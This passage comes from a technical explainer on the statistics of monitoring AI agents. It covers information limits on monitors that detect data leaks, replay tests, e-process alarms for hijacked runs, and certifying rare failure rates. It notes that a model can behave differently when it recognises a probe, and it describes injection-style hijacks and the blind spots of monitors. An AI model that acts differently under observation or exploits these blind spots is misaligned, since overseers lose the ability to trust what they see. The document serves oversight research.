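and the difference in the last bracket is at most TV(P₀, P₁), which is the largest such difference over all sets. A monitor reaches the bound by approving exactly those traces that are more probable without a leak. One that makes random choices is a mixture of monitors that don't, so it cannot do better.

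Suppose 20% of leaks put an obviously wrong kind of value in the reply and the other 80% look exactly like ordinary replies. The distance is then 0.2, and no monitor can score above 60%. A monitor that blocks only the obvious leaks reaches that score, because it catches 20% of leaks and approves every clean run. At distance 0, every monitor scores 50%, however capable.

The inequality is a classical result. Xu uses it to distinguish a lack of information in the trace from a monitor's failure to use the information that is there. Xu calls the difference between the bound and a monitor's actual score the monitor's oversight gap.

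### Missing information and unused information

Xu's experiment simulates a service that holds personal data for several customers. It covers 40 domains, each with one field, such as a delivery address, and a pool of four plausible values. The program draws two values from the pool and assigns one of them, with equal probability, to the customer asking. A clean reply states that customer's value, and a leaking reply states the other. Clean and leaking replies have the same distribution, so the distance between the two distributions is 0. To make some leaks visible, the program replaces a chosen share of the leaked values with values from a different field, and the distance then equals that share.

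Nine models acted as monitors, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Their mean scores in three situations differ for different reasons:

| What a leaking reply contains | Best possible score | Simple check of the value's type | Mean of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value that could equally be the customer's own | 50% | 50% | About 50% |
| A plausible value that occurs only in leaks | 100% | 50% | 49.8% |
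| A value of the wrong type | 100% | 100% | 60.9% |

In the first row, the trace lacks the needed information. In the second, the trace contains it, but a monitor can't use it without access to the value the program picked. In the third, the information was usable, but the models mostly failed to use it. The best model scored only 70%, although the simple check is a 20-line program.

Much of this failure came from the instructions. Adding a request to check whether the value was of the right kind for the field raised the mean score of seven models from 58.9% to 83.8%. With indistinguishable leaks, the same request left them at chance, as the theorem requires. Xu concludes that capability does not explain most of the shortfall and found no clear link between a model's capability and its score, though nine models are too few to detect a moderate one. The models are mostly from 2024 and 2025,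 and newer ones may notice a misplaced blood group without the request, but they would still score 50% on the first row.

A second run supplies the missing information. Xu tested this with indistinguishable leaks, with and without a rule telling the monitor to block the reply if the stated value differed between runs:

| What the monitor has | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4%, imagining the second run |
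| An executed second run with different data for the other customer | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The customer's true value | 68.2% | 100% |

Imagining a second run does not help, because the models cannot predict what it would contain. Their imagined value matched the real one 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing from the pool. Most often they repeated the value they had just been given. When Xu let them answer that they could not verify the reply, they gave that answer, which was correct, in only 12.6% of cases.

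The benefit of replay varied with the model and the requirement. For sycophancy, where the second run reverses the user's stated opinion, the mean score with a second run and a rule was 83.9%, but one model stayed at 50%. When runs grew from 2 to 64 turns, two of seven models lost up to 39 points, while the others held steady or improved. A firm would therefore have to test its monitor on the requirement and run length it cares about.

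Xu also reproduced a real leak in widely used server software for language models, where a cache flaw could send one customer's text to another. Models given one run scored 51.0%, and those given a second run and the rule scored 92.6%. Such a leak happens below the agent's tool calls, so tracing data through the assistant's log would not reveal it.

Such tests easily go wrong. In an earlier version of the benchmark, the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, and the monitors partly relied on this pattern, even though two leading language models had certified all 40 domains as impossible to judge from one run. Correcting the pattern overturned three of Xu's findings, so the final version assigns the values by coin toss.

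### When replies are random

If the assistant varies its replies, Baker may get 5% in one run and 10% in the next for reasons unrelated to Adams. Isolation must then mean that Adams's data does not affect the distribution of replies to Baker. Pandey and colleagues prefer this definition for random agents because requiring identical replies would also forbid variation that reveals nothing about Adams.

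Two runs can no longer prove a leak. If the replies 5% and 10% are both possible whether or not Adams's settlement is in the mailbox, a compliant assistant could produce any finite series of replies that a leaking one could. Xu's second theorem states that no finite sample can certify a violation with zero error whenever the distributions share support, meaning that they have the same possible outputs. A large sample can still make compliance very implausible.

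A monitor needs on the order of 1/ε² replays under each condition to distinguish no difference from a total variation distance of ε at a fixed error rate. This many are necessary because each replay adds only about 2ε² to the statistical divergence between the two hypotheses. When there are only two possible outputs, comparing how often each occurs is enough to match this bound.

Suppose the assistant offers the larger discount in 50% of its replies when Adams's settlement is absent and in 60% when it is present. Detecting this difference with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a miss takes about 500 replays with the settlement and 500 without it. If the rate with the settlement is 55% instead, it takes about 2,100 of each.

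The number of replays needed grows with the number of possible outputs. If a reply can take m values and the clean distribution is unknown, the number is on the order of the larger of m^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and m^(1/2)/ε². For ε = 0.1, that is roughly a hundred replays when m = 2 and about 10,000 when m = 10,000. A free-text reply has far more than 10,000 possible wordings.

A monitor can detect large leaks with few replays, even when the wording varies. In one of Xu's tests, the leaking service stated a value belonging to whichever other customer was present, and the monitor compared only that value across k replays with newly drawn customers. It could miss the leak only if all k draws gave the same value out of four possible values, which has probability 4^(1−k). The best possible expected scores are 87.5% for two replays and 99.2% for four. The models scored 88.4% and 99.3%, slightly higher because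 of sampling noise.

### Choosing what to compare

Comparing only the discount keeps replay cheap, but the assistant could reveal Adams's data elsewhere in the reply. Xu tested replies with a second detail, mentioned in passing, that could also leak:

| What the monitor compares | Leaks in the main field caught | Leaks in the other detail caught | Clean replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main field only | 99.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
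| Everything | 100% | 90.4% | 75.7% |

A third theorem quantifies the trade-off. Suppose a reply is divided into parts that vary independently, and the monitor blocks the reply if any part in a chosen set S differs between two runs. Let P be the probability that a leak falls in S, and β the probability that no part of S varies for harmless reasons. The monitor's balanced accuracy is then ½ · (1 + P · β). Adding a part to S raises P but lowers β.

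If each of ten parts is equally likely to carry the leak and varies harmlessly 20% of the time, the monitor does best by comparing four or five parts, but it scores only 58%. If harmless variation falls to 2%, the monitor can compare all ten parts and score 91%. Reducing harmless variation therefore helps much more than choosing the best set of parts. The firm could reduce it by comparing the meaning of each part, such as the amount offered, instead of its wording.

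Pandey and colleagues encountered the same problem when they audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the scheduling leak. Their first analysis found a significant difference between the runs with an ordinary meeting and those with a confidential interview. In the raw replies, however, the model had offered the same slots in both conditions, and the program had been counting a word that happened to vary. After correcting the comparison, they found no leak in 80 episodes, so the leak rate is below 3.7% with 95% confidence.

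### When an agent can be replayed

Replay is practical for the reply to Baker. The firm can hold back the draft, copy the mailbox, replace Adams's emails with invented ones and run the assistant again from the same point. Searching the copy affects nobody, and the firm can compare the two discounts before it sends anything. This requires a second run and delays the reply.

The comparison would be more precise if the model's outputs were repeatable, which Thinking Machines achieved by fixing the order of the server's calculations. If Adams's emails never enter the model's input and everything else is identical, changing them should leave the text unchanged, so any difference would prove that something had leaked, for example through a cache. If his emails do enter the input, changing them may alter the wording without revealing anything about him, so the firm again has to choose which parts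 to compare.

Replaying a payment is harder, because running pay(17) again may move the money twice. The firm can connect the second run to a simulated payment service that returns the recorded answers, but this works only while the two runs make the same calls. If the second run pays invoice 18 first, the recording has no answer for that call, and the service has to generate one. Any later difference between the runs may come from the generated answer rather than from Adams's data. People's responses are also hard to replay. The owner cannot approve an invoice as if nobody had asked before, and a supplier who has already received an email will react differently to a second one. Replay is therefore most useful for drafts, tasks that only read data, and decisions that the firm can examine before anything irreversible happens.

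Replay is also an unreliable way to check the requirement that a model behave the same when observed. Xu points out that a system can behave differently when it recognises a probe, so matching replays are evidence only about those executions. If the assistant recognises the copied mailbox as a test, it may behave well in both runs, and the runs will match. A developer can remove such clues from one of the runs, but cannot directly check whether the model noticed any that remain.

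When replay is impossible, the firm can restrict what the assistant sees. Pandey and colleagues suggest generating each disclosure only from information authorised for its purpose. If the assistant answers Baker in a session that contains only her emails and the firm's general price list, Adams's settlement can't influence the discount through the prompt. The firm loses any useful context from the other emails, but a monitor can check from a single trace which documents entered the session. The monitor still wouldn't detect a leak inside the server.

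## How can an alarm during a run carry a statistical guarantee?

An email from a stranger may contain hidden instructions that hijack the assistant for the rest of a run. Suppose a judge reads every step and flags suspicious-looking ones. It mistakenly flags 1% of steps in a normal run and flags 5% of steps in a hijacked run. One flag is weak evidence of a hijack, because a normal run of 100 steps has a 63% chance of containing at least one, but several flags close together are unlikely to occur by chance. The firm wants an alarm that goes off while a hijacked run is still in progress, but goes off in at most 5% of normal runs, however long they last.

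The null hypothesis is the assumption that nothing is wrong, which here means that each step has a 1% chance of a flag. The competing assumption, called the alternative, is that the chance is 5% from the first step. For now, we assume that flags on different steps are independent.

### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

An ordinary significance test fixes the number of observations in advance. If the firm checks the count once, after step 100, it can sound the alarm at four or more flags, and only 1.8% of normal runs will cause a false alarm.

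Suppose the firm instead repeats the test after every step, each time using the smallest number of flags that a normal run has at most a 5% chance of reaching. It then sounds the alarm at one flag in the first 5 steps, two in the first 35, three in the first 82, and so on. Each check has a less than 5% chance of a false alarm, but failing any one check sets off the alarm, and 11% of normal runs fail at least one within 100 steps. The chance of a false alarm approaches 100% if the run continues indefinitely.

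The problem is worse when each check uses new data. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates that if each check has a 5% false-alarm probability, the chance of at least one false alarm is 22.6% after 5 independent checks, 40.1% after 10 and 64.2% after 20. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) links such "peeking" at results to the recent reproducibility crisis in science.

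It also affects monitors of AI systems. *Who Drifted* (2026) compares methods for detecting changes in systems that use language models as judges. A significance test on a moving window of recent data, which the paper calls the industry default, raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another. An e-process, a kind of score explained below, raised them on 3%.

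### Wald's test

In the 1940s, Abraham Wald developed a test for quality control in manufacturing that lets an inspector look at the result after every item. After n observations, the test computes how much more probable the data are under the alternative than under the null hypothesis:

Rₙ = P(flags so far | 5% rate) / P(flags so far | 1% rate)

Each flagged step multiplies this likelihood ratio by 0.05/0.01 = 5, and each unflagged step multiplies it by 0.95/0.99 ≈ 0.96. The inspector rejects the null hypothesis when the ratio reaches an upper threshold, accepts it when the ratio falls to a lower one, and otherwise continues. For a false-alarm probability near α and a miss probability near β, Wald set the thresholds at (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α), which are 18 and about 0.11 when α = 5% and β = 10%. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error probabilities uses fewer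 observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

Accepting the null hypothesis ends the test. This suits inspecting a batch of machine parts better than monitoring an agent, which may still receive a malicious email later in the run. A monitor can instead drop the lower threshold, keep watching until the run ends, and sound the alarm at an upper threshold of 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%.

### Why an alarm at 1/α is safe

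If the null hypothesis is true, the expected factor by which the next step multiplies the ratio is

0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 0.05 + 0.95 = 1.

If the null hypothesis is true, the ratio therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 euro and bets at fair odds. The gambler may get lucky for a while but cannot expect to gain. A *test martingale* is a score that starts at 1, never becomes negative and, under the null hypothesis, has an expected next value equal to its current value, given everything observed so far.

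An *e-process* is more general. It is a nonnegative running score whose expected value is at most 1 at every stopping time if the null hypothesis is true. A stopping time is any rule for when to stop that uses only what has happened so far. Every test martingale is an e-process. Ramdas and Wang note that the term is only about five years old, although the main result about such scores goes back to Jean Ville's work of 1939. Ville's inequality says that if the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the score ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The proof is short:

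1. Choose any number of steps n. Let the gambler stop as soon as the score reaches 1/α, or after n steps if it has not done so.
2. This rule is a stopping time, so the expected final score is at most 1.
3. Runs with an alarm end with a score of at least 1/α, and all other runs end with at least 0. The expected final score is therefore at least (1/α) × P(alarm within n steps).
4. Together, these two facts give P(alarm within n steps) ≤ α.
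5. This holds for every n, so it holds for the whole run, however long it is.

The proof assumes only that, whatever has happened so far, the next step of a normal run has at most a 1% chance of a flag, so the steps need not be independent. If the chance is below 1%, the expected factor is below 1 and the gambler loses money on average.

Correlated errors can still break this condition. If the judge misreads the firm's email signature, for example, one false flag makes the next almost certain, and the score quickly passes 20 in a normal run. A useful e-process exists only for some null hypotheses.

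### Two runs with three flags each

Suppose one run has flags at steps 12, 30 and 41, and another at steps 12, 60 and 100. The alarm sounds at 20.

| Moment | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| First flag | Step 12: score 3.2 | Step 12: score 3.2 |
| Just before the second flag | Step 29: 1.6 | Step 59: 0.5 |
| Second flag | Step 30: 7.9 | Step 60: 2.3 |
| Just before the third flag | Step 40: 5.2 | Step 99: 0.5 |
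| Third flag | Step 41: 26.1, alarm | Step 100: 2.3, no alarm |

The runs have the same number of flags, but only the first has them close enough together to set off the alarm. About 39 unflagged steps cancel the effect of one flag, so the alarm sounds if the second flag comes by step 7, the third by step 47 or the fourth by step 87. Each further flag extends the limit by about 40 steps.

To find how long the alarm takes in a hijacked run, it is easier to work with logarithms, because the factors then add up. At a flag rate of 5%, the logarithm of the score grows on average by

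0.05 × ln 5 + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.99) ≈ 0.0413

per step. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.00, and 3.00/0.0413 gives about 73 steps. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, prove that this kind of estimate is accurate for likelihood ratios when the threshold is high, under some technical conditions.

The estimate ignores overshoot. The alarm always sounds at a flag, which multiplies the score by 5, so the final score can be anywhere from 20 to 100. The true average is therefore between 73 and 112 steps. Overshoot also reduces the share of normal runs that set off the alarm to about 3%, below the permitted 5%.

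A hijacked run may end before the alarm sounds. The probability of an alarm during such a run is 42% within 47 steps and 69% within 100. Detection also depends on the alternative hypothesis being roughly right. If hijacked runs actually have flags on 2% of their steps, the score shrinks on average, and most of them go undetected. The false-alarm limit still holds, because its proof uses only the behaviour of normal runs.

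### Learning the score from past runs

A firm rarely knows the two flag rates, and many judges output a number instead of a flag. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) learns the score from past runs. After each step, a verifier (a judge that rates the agent's progress) outputs a number, such as 0.7 for a 70% chance that the final answer will be correct. The null hypothesis is that the run will succeed, so a false alarm is an alarm on a run that would have succeeded.

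The sequences of verifier scores follow one probability distribution in successful runs, p₁, and another in failed runs, p₀. After t steps, the monitor computes

Rₜ = p₀(s₁ … sₜ) / p₁(s₁ … sₜ).

This is Wald's ratio for whole sequences, so it allows for dependence between steps. For example, a low score may mean less if the previous one was also low. If the firm knew both distributions, Rₜ would be a test martingale, and no other e-process would have a higher expected logarithm in failed runs at any stopping time. In that sense, it would be the best e-process for catching failures.

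Distributions over whole sequences are hard to estimate, but by Bayes' rule the ratio equals the odds of failure given the scores so far, divided by the odds of failure before any scores. A classifier can estimate the first of these, and Sadhuka and colleagues train a separate logistic regression for each step. Suppose 70% of past runs succeeded, and after three scores the classifier gives the current run a 40% chance of success. The odds of failure have risen from 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43 to 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so R₃ = 3.5.

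Sadhuka and colleagues show that sounding the alarm whenever the estimated chance of success falls below 1% can stop many runs that would have succeeded, even if the estimates are exactly right. Suppose a verifier correctly gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the remaining 1% a 50% chance. Successful runs from the large group then make up 0.495% of all runs, and those from the small group make up 0.5%. The alarm stops the whole large group, which contains about half of all the runs that would have succeeded.

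### Setting the threshold from calibration runs

A learned ratio is only approximately a martingale, so an alarm at 1/α may go off too often. E-valuator therefore takes its threshold from data, in four steps:

1. The firm collects runs with known outcomes and splits them at random into two halves.
2. It trains the classifiers on one half.
3. For each successful run in the other half, it computes the ratio after every step and records the highest value.
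4. It sorts these maxima and chooses one of them as the threshold, leaving a margin for sampling error.

A successful run sets off a false alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold, so this single score accounts for all the repeated checks during the run.

Suppose the firm wants a false-alarm rate of at most 5% and accepts a 5% risk that unlucky calibration runs lead to a higher rate. With 59 successful runs, it can use the highest of the 59 maxima as the threshold. This threshold is too low only if all 59 maxima fall in the lower 95% of their distribution, which has probability 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%. With 58 runs the probability is 5.1%, which exceeds the accepted risk even for the highest maximum, so the method never sounds an alarm. Lowering the false-alarm limit to 1% at the same risk requires 299 successful runs.

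These numbers count only the successful runs in one half of the data. If 50% of the agent's runs succeed, the firm needs about 236 labelled runs to get 59 successful ones in that half.

The calculation assumes that the calibration runs and future runs are independent draws from the same distribution, so 59 attempts to pay the same invoice do not count as 59 runs. In one of Gao's tests of an agent using a business website, the calibration data contained only 23 independent safe cases. These were too few to set a threshold, so the monitor raised no alarms, and Gao does not count the lack of false alarms as a success.

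A weaker guarantee needs fewer runs and requires only *exchangeability*, which means that every order of the runs is equally probable. If 19 calibration runs and one new run are exchangeable, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest maximum, so the new run exceeds the other 19 with a probability of at most 5%. But this probability is an average over all the calibration sets the firm might have collected. Even if the runs are independent, a firm that uses the highest of 19 maxima as its alarm threshold can have a 14% chance of a false-alarm rate above 10%. With 59 runs, that chance is 0.2%.

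### How well E-valuator worked

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six datasets of mathematical problems and general or medical questions. The agents were Aviary and OctoTools, which call tools, and Claude Sonnet 4, which reasoned step by step. A run counted as a failure if its final answer was wrong. For each dataset, they calibrated the method on 20% of the runs and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 50 random splits.

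E-valuator kept false alarms within the chosen limit on all six datasets. The results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, show how it compares with other methods at a limit of 40%:

| Method | False alarms | Failed runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score, with the limit as the cut-off | 60% | 84% |
| Learned ratio, with a threshold based on Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
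| Raw verifier score, with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator: learned ratio, with a calibrated threshold | 31% | 78% |

The last two methods set their thresholds the same way, so the learned ratio accounts for the difference between them. But a limit of 40% is far too loose for an assistant that pays invoices, and a stricter limit would catch fewer failures.

Stopping runs that are likely to fail can also save tokens, but the savings were modest. On a set of competition math problems, the agent kept 86% of its original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would have kept about 84% of the accuracy. The best result was 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the tokens. One limit was the verifiers, which rated a successful run above a failed one only 59% to 70% of the time, depending on the dataset.

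### A single threshold can do as well

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared E-valuator with a simpler monitor that raises the alarm as soon as the raw score drops below a fixed threshold. They calibrated that threshold on past runs in two ways, one that limits the false-alarm rate on average and one that limits it with high probability. They also tested two versions of E-valuator, one that raises the alarm at 1/α and one that uses a calibrated threshold.

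The first experiment tested whether the monitors could detect wrong solutions to mathematical problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral 7B solved 26%. All the monitors stayed within their false-alarm limits except the version of E-valuator that raises an alarm at 1/α, which exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions. That version can exceed its limit because it applies Ville's inequality to an estimated ratio.

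The simple monitor with the high-probability threshold caught about as many wrong solutions as the calibrated E-valuator. It raised its alarms about halfway through the solution, much earlier than E-valuator did. In a second experiment, the simple monitors caught more harmful output in a dataset of single replies, while the calibrated E-valuator caught more in conversations where people had tried to provoke a model.

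These results are hard to reconcile with those of Sadhuka and colleagues, who found that a calibrated threshold on the raw score caught fewer failures and usually caught them later. One possible reason is that the studies used different verifiers, and a learned ratio improves less on a raw score that already separates good runs from bad ones. The two studies also measure delay differently. Schirmer and colleagues average only over the failures that each monitor catches, so a monitor that catches extra failures near the end of a run looks slower. For a firm with few labelled runs, the simple threshold is a sensible first choice because it needs no classifiers and can use all runs for calibration.

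The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of method. At a false-alarm limit of 30%, the monitors caught over 90% of Mistral's wrong solutions with the verifier's score, but around 50% when Schirmer and colleagues replaced it with the model's own token probabilities, which require no extra computation.

### Learning which steps to flag

*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the flags of the original example but learns when to raise them. Its algorithm combines simple facts about the run so far, such as "this tool call failed" and "the agent has repeated an earlier action", into a rule that people can read. The rule should fire often in failing runs and less often in successful ones. As in the example, the score grows at each step where the rule fires and shrinks at every other step.

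The method was tested on a coding agent based on Ministral 3 8B, a small open model, with 180 runs for learning and 120 for testing. The monitor stopped 29 of the 98 runs that would have failed and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded. This saved 34% of the tokens and raised the success rate among the completed runs from 18% to 22%.

The false-alarm rate was thus 14%, although the alarm threshold of 100 corresponds to α = 1%. Here α covers only false alarms that occur by chance in typical successful runs. Chen and colleagues allow another 10% for successful runs in which the rule fires unusually often, so the simplest version of their theorem limits the total false-alarm rate to 11%. The observed 14% comes from only 22 successful runs and is compatible with a true rate from 3% to 35%. A firm that reads "α = 1%" in a monitor's description should check whether it limits the whole false-alarm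 rate.

### What the false-alarm limit covers

The limit applies only to the error defined by the null hypothesis. *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) uses an e-process to decide when a language model has written enough to answer a question. The guarantee limits how often the method stops too early, as judged by a statistical measure of accumulated information. Even with an additional check on correctness, 10.9% of the stopped outputs were wrong, which is consistent with the guarantee because it does not cover correctness.

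Limiting false alarms does not limit how many failing runs the monitor misses. Sadhuka and colleagues point out that a firm can limit misses instead by swapping the hypotheses, so that the null hypothesis is that the run will fail and a high score clears it. The monitor then wrongly clears at most a fraction α of failing runs. However, every run remains suspect until its score is high enough, and some good runs never reach that score. This could work for payments that can be delayed.

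Schirmer and colleagues limit misses by calibrating their simple threshold on unsafe runs. Misses stayed within the limit, but strict limits led to many false alarms. When violations are rare, this kind of calibration requires labeling many runs. To limit misses to 5% with the same confidence as before, the firm needs 59 runs that contain a violation. If 1% of its runs contain one, it has to label about 5,900 runs to find those 59.

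For a calibrated monitor, the false-alarm limit is also an average over runs like those used for calibration. It allows 50 false alarms in 1,000 normal runs, and all 50 could come from one customer whose emails are unusual. Gao found a small example of this in AgentDojo, the collection of agent runs under attack. One monitor raised false alarms in 2 of 75 safe cases, and both were among the 14 that involved the messaging service Slack.

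New runs may also differ from the calibration runs without anyone noticing. Gao calibrated another monitor on 100 safe cases from AgentDojo to keep its false-alarm rate at or below 10%. On new tasks from the same collection, with the same model and code, it raised false alarms in 14 of 75 safe cases, or 19%. If the old and new cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of at least 14 false alarms would have been 0.2%. Differences are likely to be larger when a firm updates the model or connects a new tool.

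A monitor can stay within its false-alarm limit and still detect no failures. If the verifier's scores have the same distribution in successful and failed runs, the true ratio stays at 1 throughout the run, so an alarm with a threshold of 20 never sounds.

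## Which claims about an agent's failure rate can be tested?

The rate rule allows a violation in at most 1% of the assistant's runs. This is a claim about the probability distribution that the runs come from, so each finished run now counts as a single observation, either clean or violating. Suppose for now that the runs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution and that the firm recognises every violation.

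### An exact criterion

A test of a claim about an agent's failure rate should eventually reject the claim with probability 1 if it is false, and should have a probability of at most α of ever rejecting it if it is true. Aaditya Ramdas, in *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models*, proves exactly when such a test exists.

The laws under which the claim is true form the null hypothesis, and the laws that the firm wants to detect are the alternatives. The test exists if and only if someone can write a numbered list of events, each about a fixed finite number of runs, such that every alternative Q satisfies

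Q(B) > sup P(B)

for at least one event B on the list. The supremum covers all laws P in the null, so B must be more probable under Q than any probability it reaches or approaches under the null. The list may be infinite.

Given a test, we can take the list to be the events "the test has rejected by run 1", "the test has rejected by run 2", and so on. Under the null, each has probability at most α. Under an alternative, their probabilities climb to 1, so at least one exceeds α.

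The list can be turned into a test by betting on its events. Suppose B concerns a single run and has probability at most 2% under the null and 5% under Q. A gambler bets on B in every run, at odds that would be fair if its probability were 2%. Under the null the money does not grow on average, but under Q it grows exponentially if each stake is a small enough fraction of the current money. Because the events are numbered, the gambler can divide the starting money among all of them, with half for the first, a quarter for the second and so on, and spread each share over many stake sizes. Whichever alternative is true, some share grows without limit, so the total eventually passes 1/α times the starting money. The total is an e-process, so if the claim is true, Ville's inequality limits the probability that the total ever passes that threshold to α.

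Some claims can be tested only with events that involve more than one run. Suppose the claim is that the assistant always gives the same reply to a given request. Any single reply is compatible with this claim, but two different replies refute it. If the assistant gives one reply 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, two runs will differ about 2% of the time, compared with 0% if the claim were true. Ramdas shows that comparing pairs of runs is always enough when the possible outcomes can be numbered, as finite text traces can.

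### Refuting and confirming a zero rate

Let p be the probability that a run contains a violation. One violation refutes the claim that p is zero, with no risk of a false rejection, because a violation has probability 0 if the claim is true. If the claim is false, each run has a positive probability of containing a violation.

No test can confirm that p is zero. Such a test would have to reject the claim that p is positive, and by the criterion that requires an event whose probability at p = 0 exceeds the supremum of its probability over all positive rates. No such event exists. The probability of any event about n runs is a polynomial in p, such as (1 − p)ⁿ for "all n runs are clean". Polynomials are continuous, so as p shrinks to zero, the event's probability approaches its value at p = 0. For example, an assistant that breaks a rule in one run in a million has a 99.97% chance of 299 clean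 runs in a row.

Confirming that p is below 1% is possible, because it means rejecting "p is at least 1%". A clean run has probability at most 99% under that claim and more than 99% at every lower rate, so a single event separates all the alternatives from the null. The exact boundary is the only difficult point:

| Claim | Can runs refute it if it is false? | Can runs confirm it if it is true? |
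|---|---|---|
| The rate is zero | Yes, with one violation | No |
| The rate is below 1% | Yes, unless the rate is exactly 1% | Yes |
| The rate is at most 1% | Yes | Yes, unless the rate is exactly 1% |
| The rate is exactly 1% | Yes | No |

### Where the comparison with safety properties stops

The table resembles the theory of finite prefixes, in which a monitor can detect every violation of a safety property and every satisfaction of a co-safety property. The resemblance is exact in one respect, because both theories identify what can be verified with open sets. Co-safety properties are the open sets of traces, and *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (Genin and Kelly, 2017) proves that, under mild conditions, the statistically verifiable claims are the open sets of probability laws. For a single failure rate, "open" has its usual meaning for sets of numbers. The claim that the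 rate is below 1% is therefore open and behaves like a co-safety property, while the claim that it is zero is closed and behaves like a safety property.

A good prefix shows with certainty that a run satisfies the property, because it rules out every trace that violates it. A finite record of clean and violating runs can't give the same certainty about a failure rate, because any rate strictly between 0 and 1 could have produced it. Genin and Kelly therefore require only that, for every limit on the error probability, some method stays within it. A firm that lowers its limit from 5% to 1% needs more runs, and no record is long enough for every limit.

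Some trace properties, such as "the first event is a request", are both safety and co-safety, so every run gets a verdict. No claim about a failure rate has this guarantee, except trivial ones. A rate can take any value between 0% and 100%, so any claim that is true of some rates and false of others has a boundary, and no amount of data can reliably distinguish the rate at the boundary from rates arbitrarily close to it on the other side. This problem disappears if the firm can assume a gap, for instance that the rate is either at most 0.5% or at least 1%.

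A monitor can also succeed in a weaker sense. If it reports "zero" until the first violation and "positive" from then on, it will, with probability 1, eventually settle on the right answer, whatever the failure rate is. But while it still reports "zero", nobody can tell whether that answer is right.

### What it costs to exclude a rare failure

At a violation rate of 1%, the probability of 299 clean runs is 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 4.95%. So 299 clean runs exclude any rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. Excluding a rate of one in 10,000 requires 29,956 clean runs. The number of clean runs required is roughly 3 divided by the rate. An assistant that completes 50 runs a day would need six days to exclude the 1% rate and about 20 months to exclude the one-in-10,000 rate.

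This plan fails if there is a single violation. The firm needs 473 runs if it decides in advance to tolerate one violation, and 628 if it tolerates two.

Alternatively, the firm can bet against the claim that the rate is at least 1% and check the score after every run. Suppose it bets on a rate of 0.5%. Each clean run multiplies the score by 0.995/0.99 ≈ 1.005, and each violation halves it. The score reaches 20 after 595 clean runs, plus about 138 more for each violation. Tolerating violations this way means a longer wait when there are none.

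How long any such test must take depends on the true rate. Ramdas proves a lower bound on the average number of runs, which for a false-confirmation limit of 5% works out as follows:

| True violation rate | Average number of runs needed to confirm "below 1%", at least |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 445 |
| 0.5% | 1,940 |
| 0.9% | 57,000 |

The required sample size grows without limit as the rate approaches 1%, so no single sample size is enough for every compliant assistant. A common sample size exists only if a fixed margin separates the alternatives from the null, as when the firm assumes a gap.

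These figures also assume that the firm identifies violations correctly. If a judge misses 10% of violating runs, 299 runs without a flag rule out only failure rates of 1.1% or more. If it also flags 1% of clean runs, the long-run share of flagged runs is at least 1%, so the firm cannot confirm a lower failure rate without correcting for the judge's errors.

### Failures that take several steps

Some failures require a long chain of events. To get a false invoice paid, a fraudster may have to get a fake supplier past the assistant's checks, have new bank details saved, persuade the assistant to request approval, and then trigger the payment. The full chain may succeed so rarely that testing whole attempts reveals almost nothing. Testers of dangerous capabilities therefore divide such a task into milestones, start the agent at the beginning of each one, and let it try a few times.

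*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what it means if every one of these tries fails. The answer depends on how much progress a failed attempt erases. Suppose an attacker makes B attempts in a campaign, each a single try at one milestone, and each attempt succeeds with a small probability p. The chance of completing k milestones during the campaign is about B·pᵏ if every failure sends the attacker back to the start. It is about (B·p)ᵏ/k! if the attacker keeps all progress.

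They apply this to a published test of Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra, in which both models failed all ten unguided tries at each of four milestones. The goal is to find the largest campaign whose chance of success is at most 1%, with 97.5% confidence:

1. Success probabilities remain plausible if they give the all-failure record a probability of at least 2.5%. The worst plausible case for four successes in a row is 8.8% at each milestone.
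2. Four successes in a row then have probability 0.088⁴, or about one in 16,600.
3. If failures erase everything, the winning streak can end at any of B − 3 attempts. The total risk is at most (B − 3)/16,600, which stays below 1% up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof extends this to 185.
4. If progress is kept, any four successes will do, and the risk exceeds 1% at the eleventh attempt. The same record certifies only 10 attempts.

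The gap widens for larger campaigns. Certifying a risk of at most one in 10,000 over a million attempts takes about 1,200 failed tries if failures erase everything, and about 16 million if they erase nothing. The firm therefore has reason to find out what the assistant retains, because if saved bank details survive a failed fraud attempt, the next attempt starts further along.

For the same effort, testing milestones is much more informative than testing whole attempts. Forty failed attempts at the entire task would show only that its success probability is below 8.8%. But the gain depends on the untested assumption that, after every possible history, the chance of passing the next milestone is no higher than the chance measured from the prepared state. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a counterexample with two milestones, in which a hidden factor makes every attempt in a campaign succeed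 or every attempt fail. If the factor is present in 8.8% of campaigns, each milestone appears to have an 8.8% success rate, and the model predicts that two attempts complete the task 0.8% of the time, when the true figure is 8.8%. A trick that fools the assistant at every step would be such a factor.

### When the auditor chooses the cases

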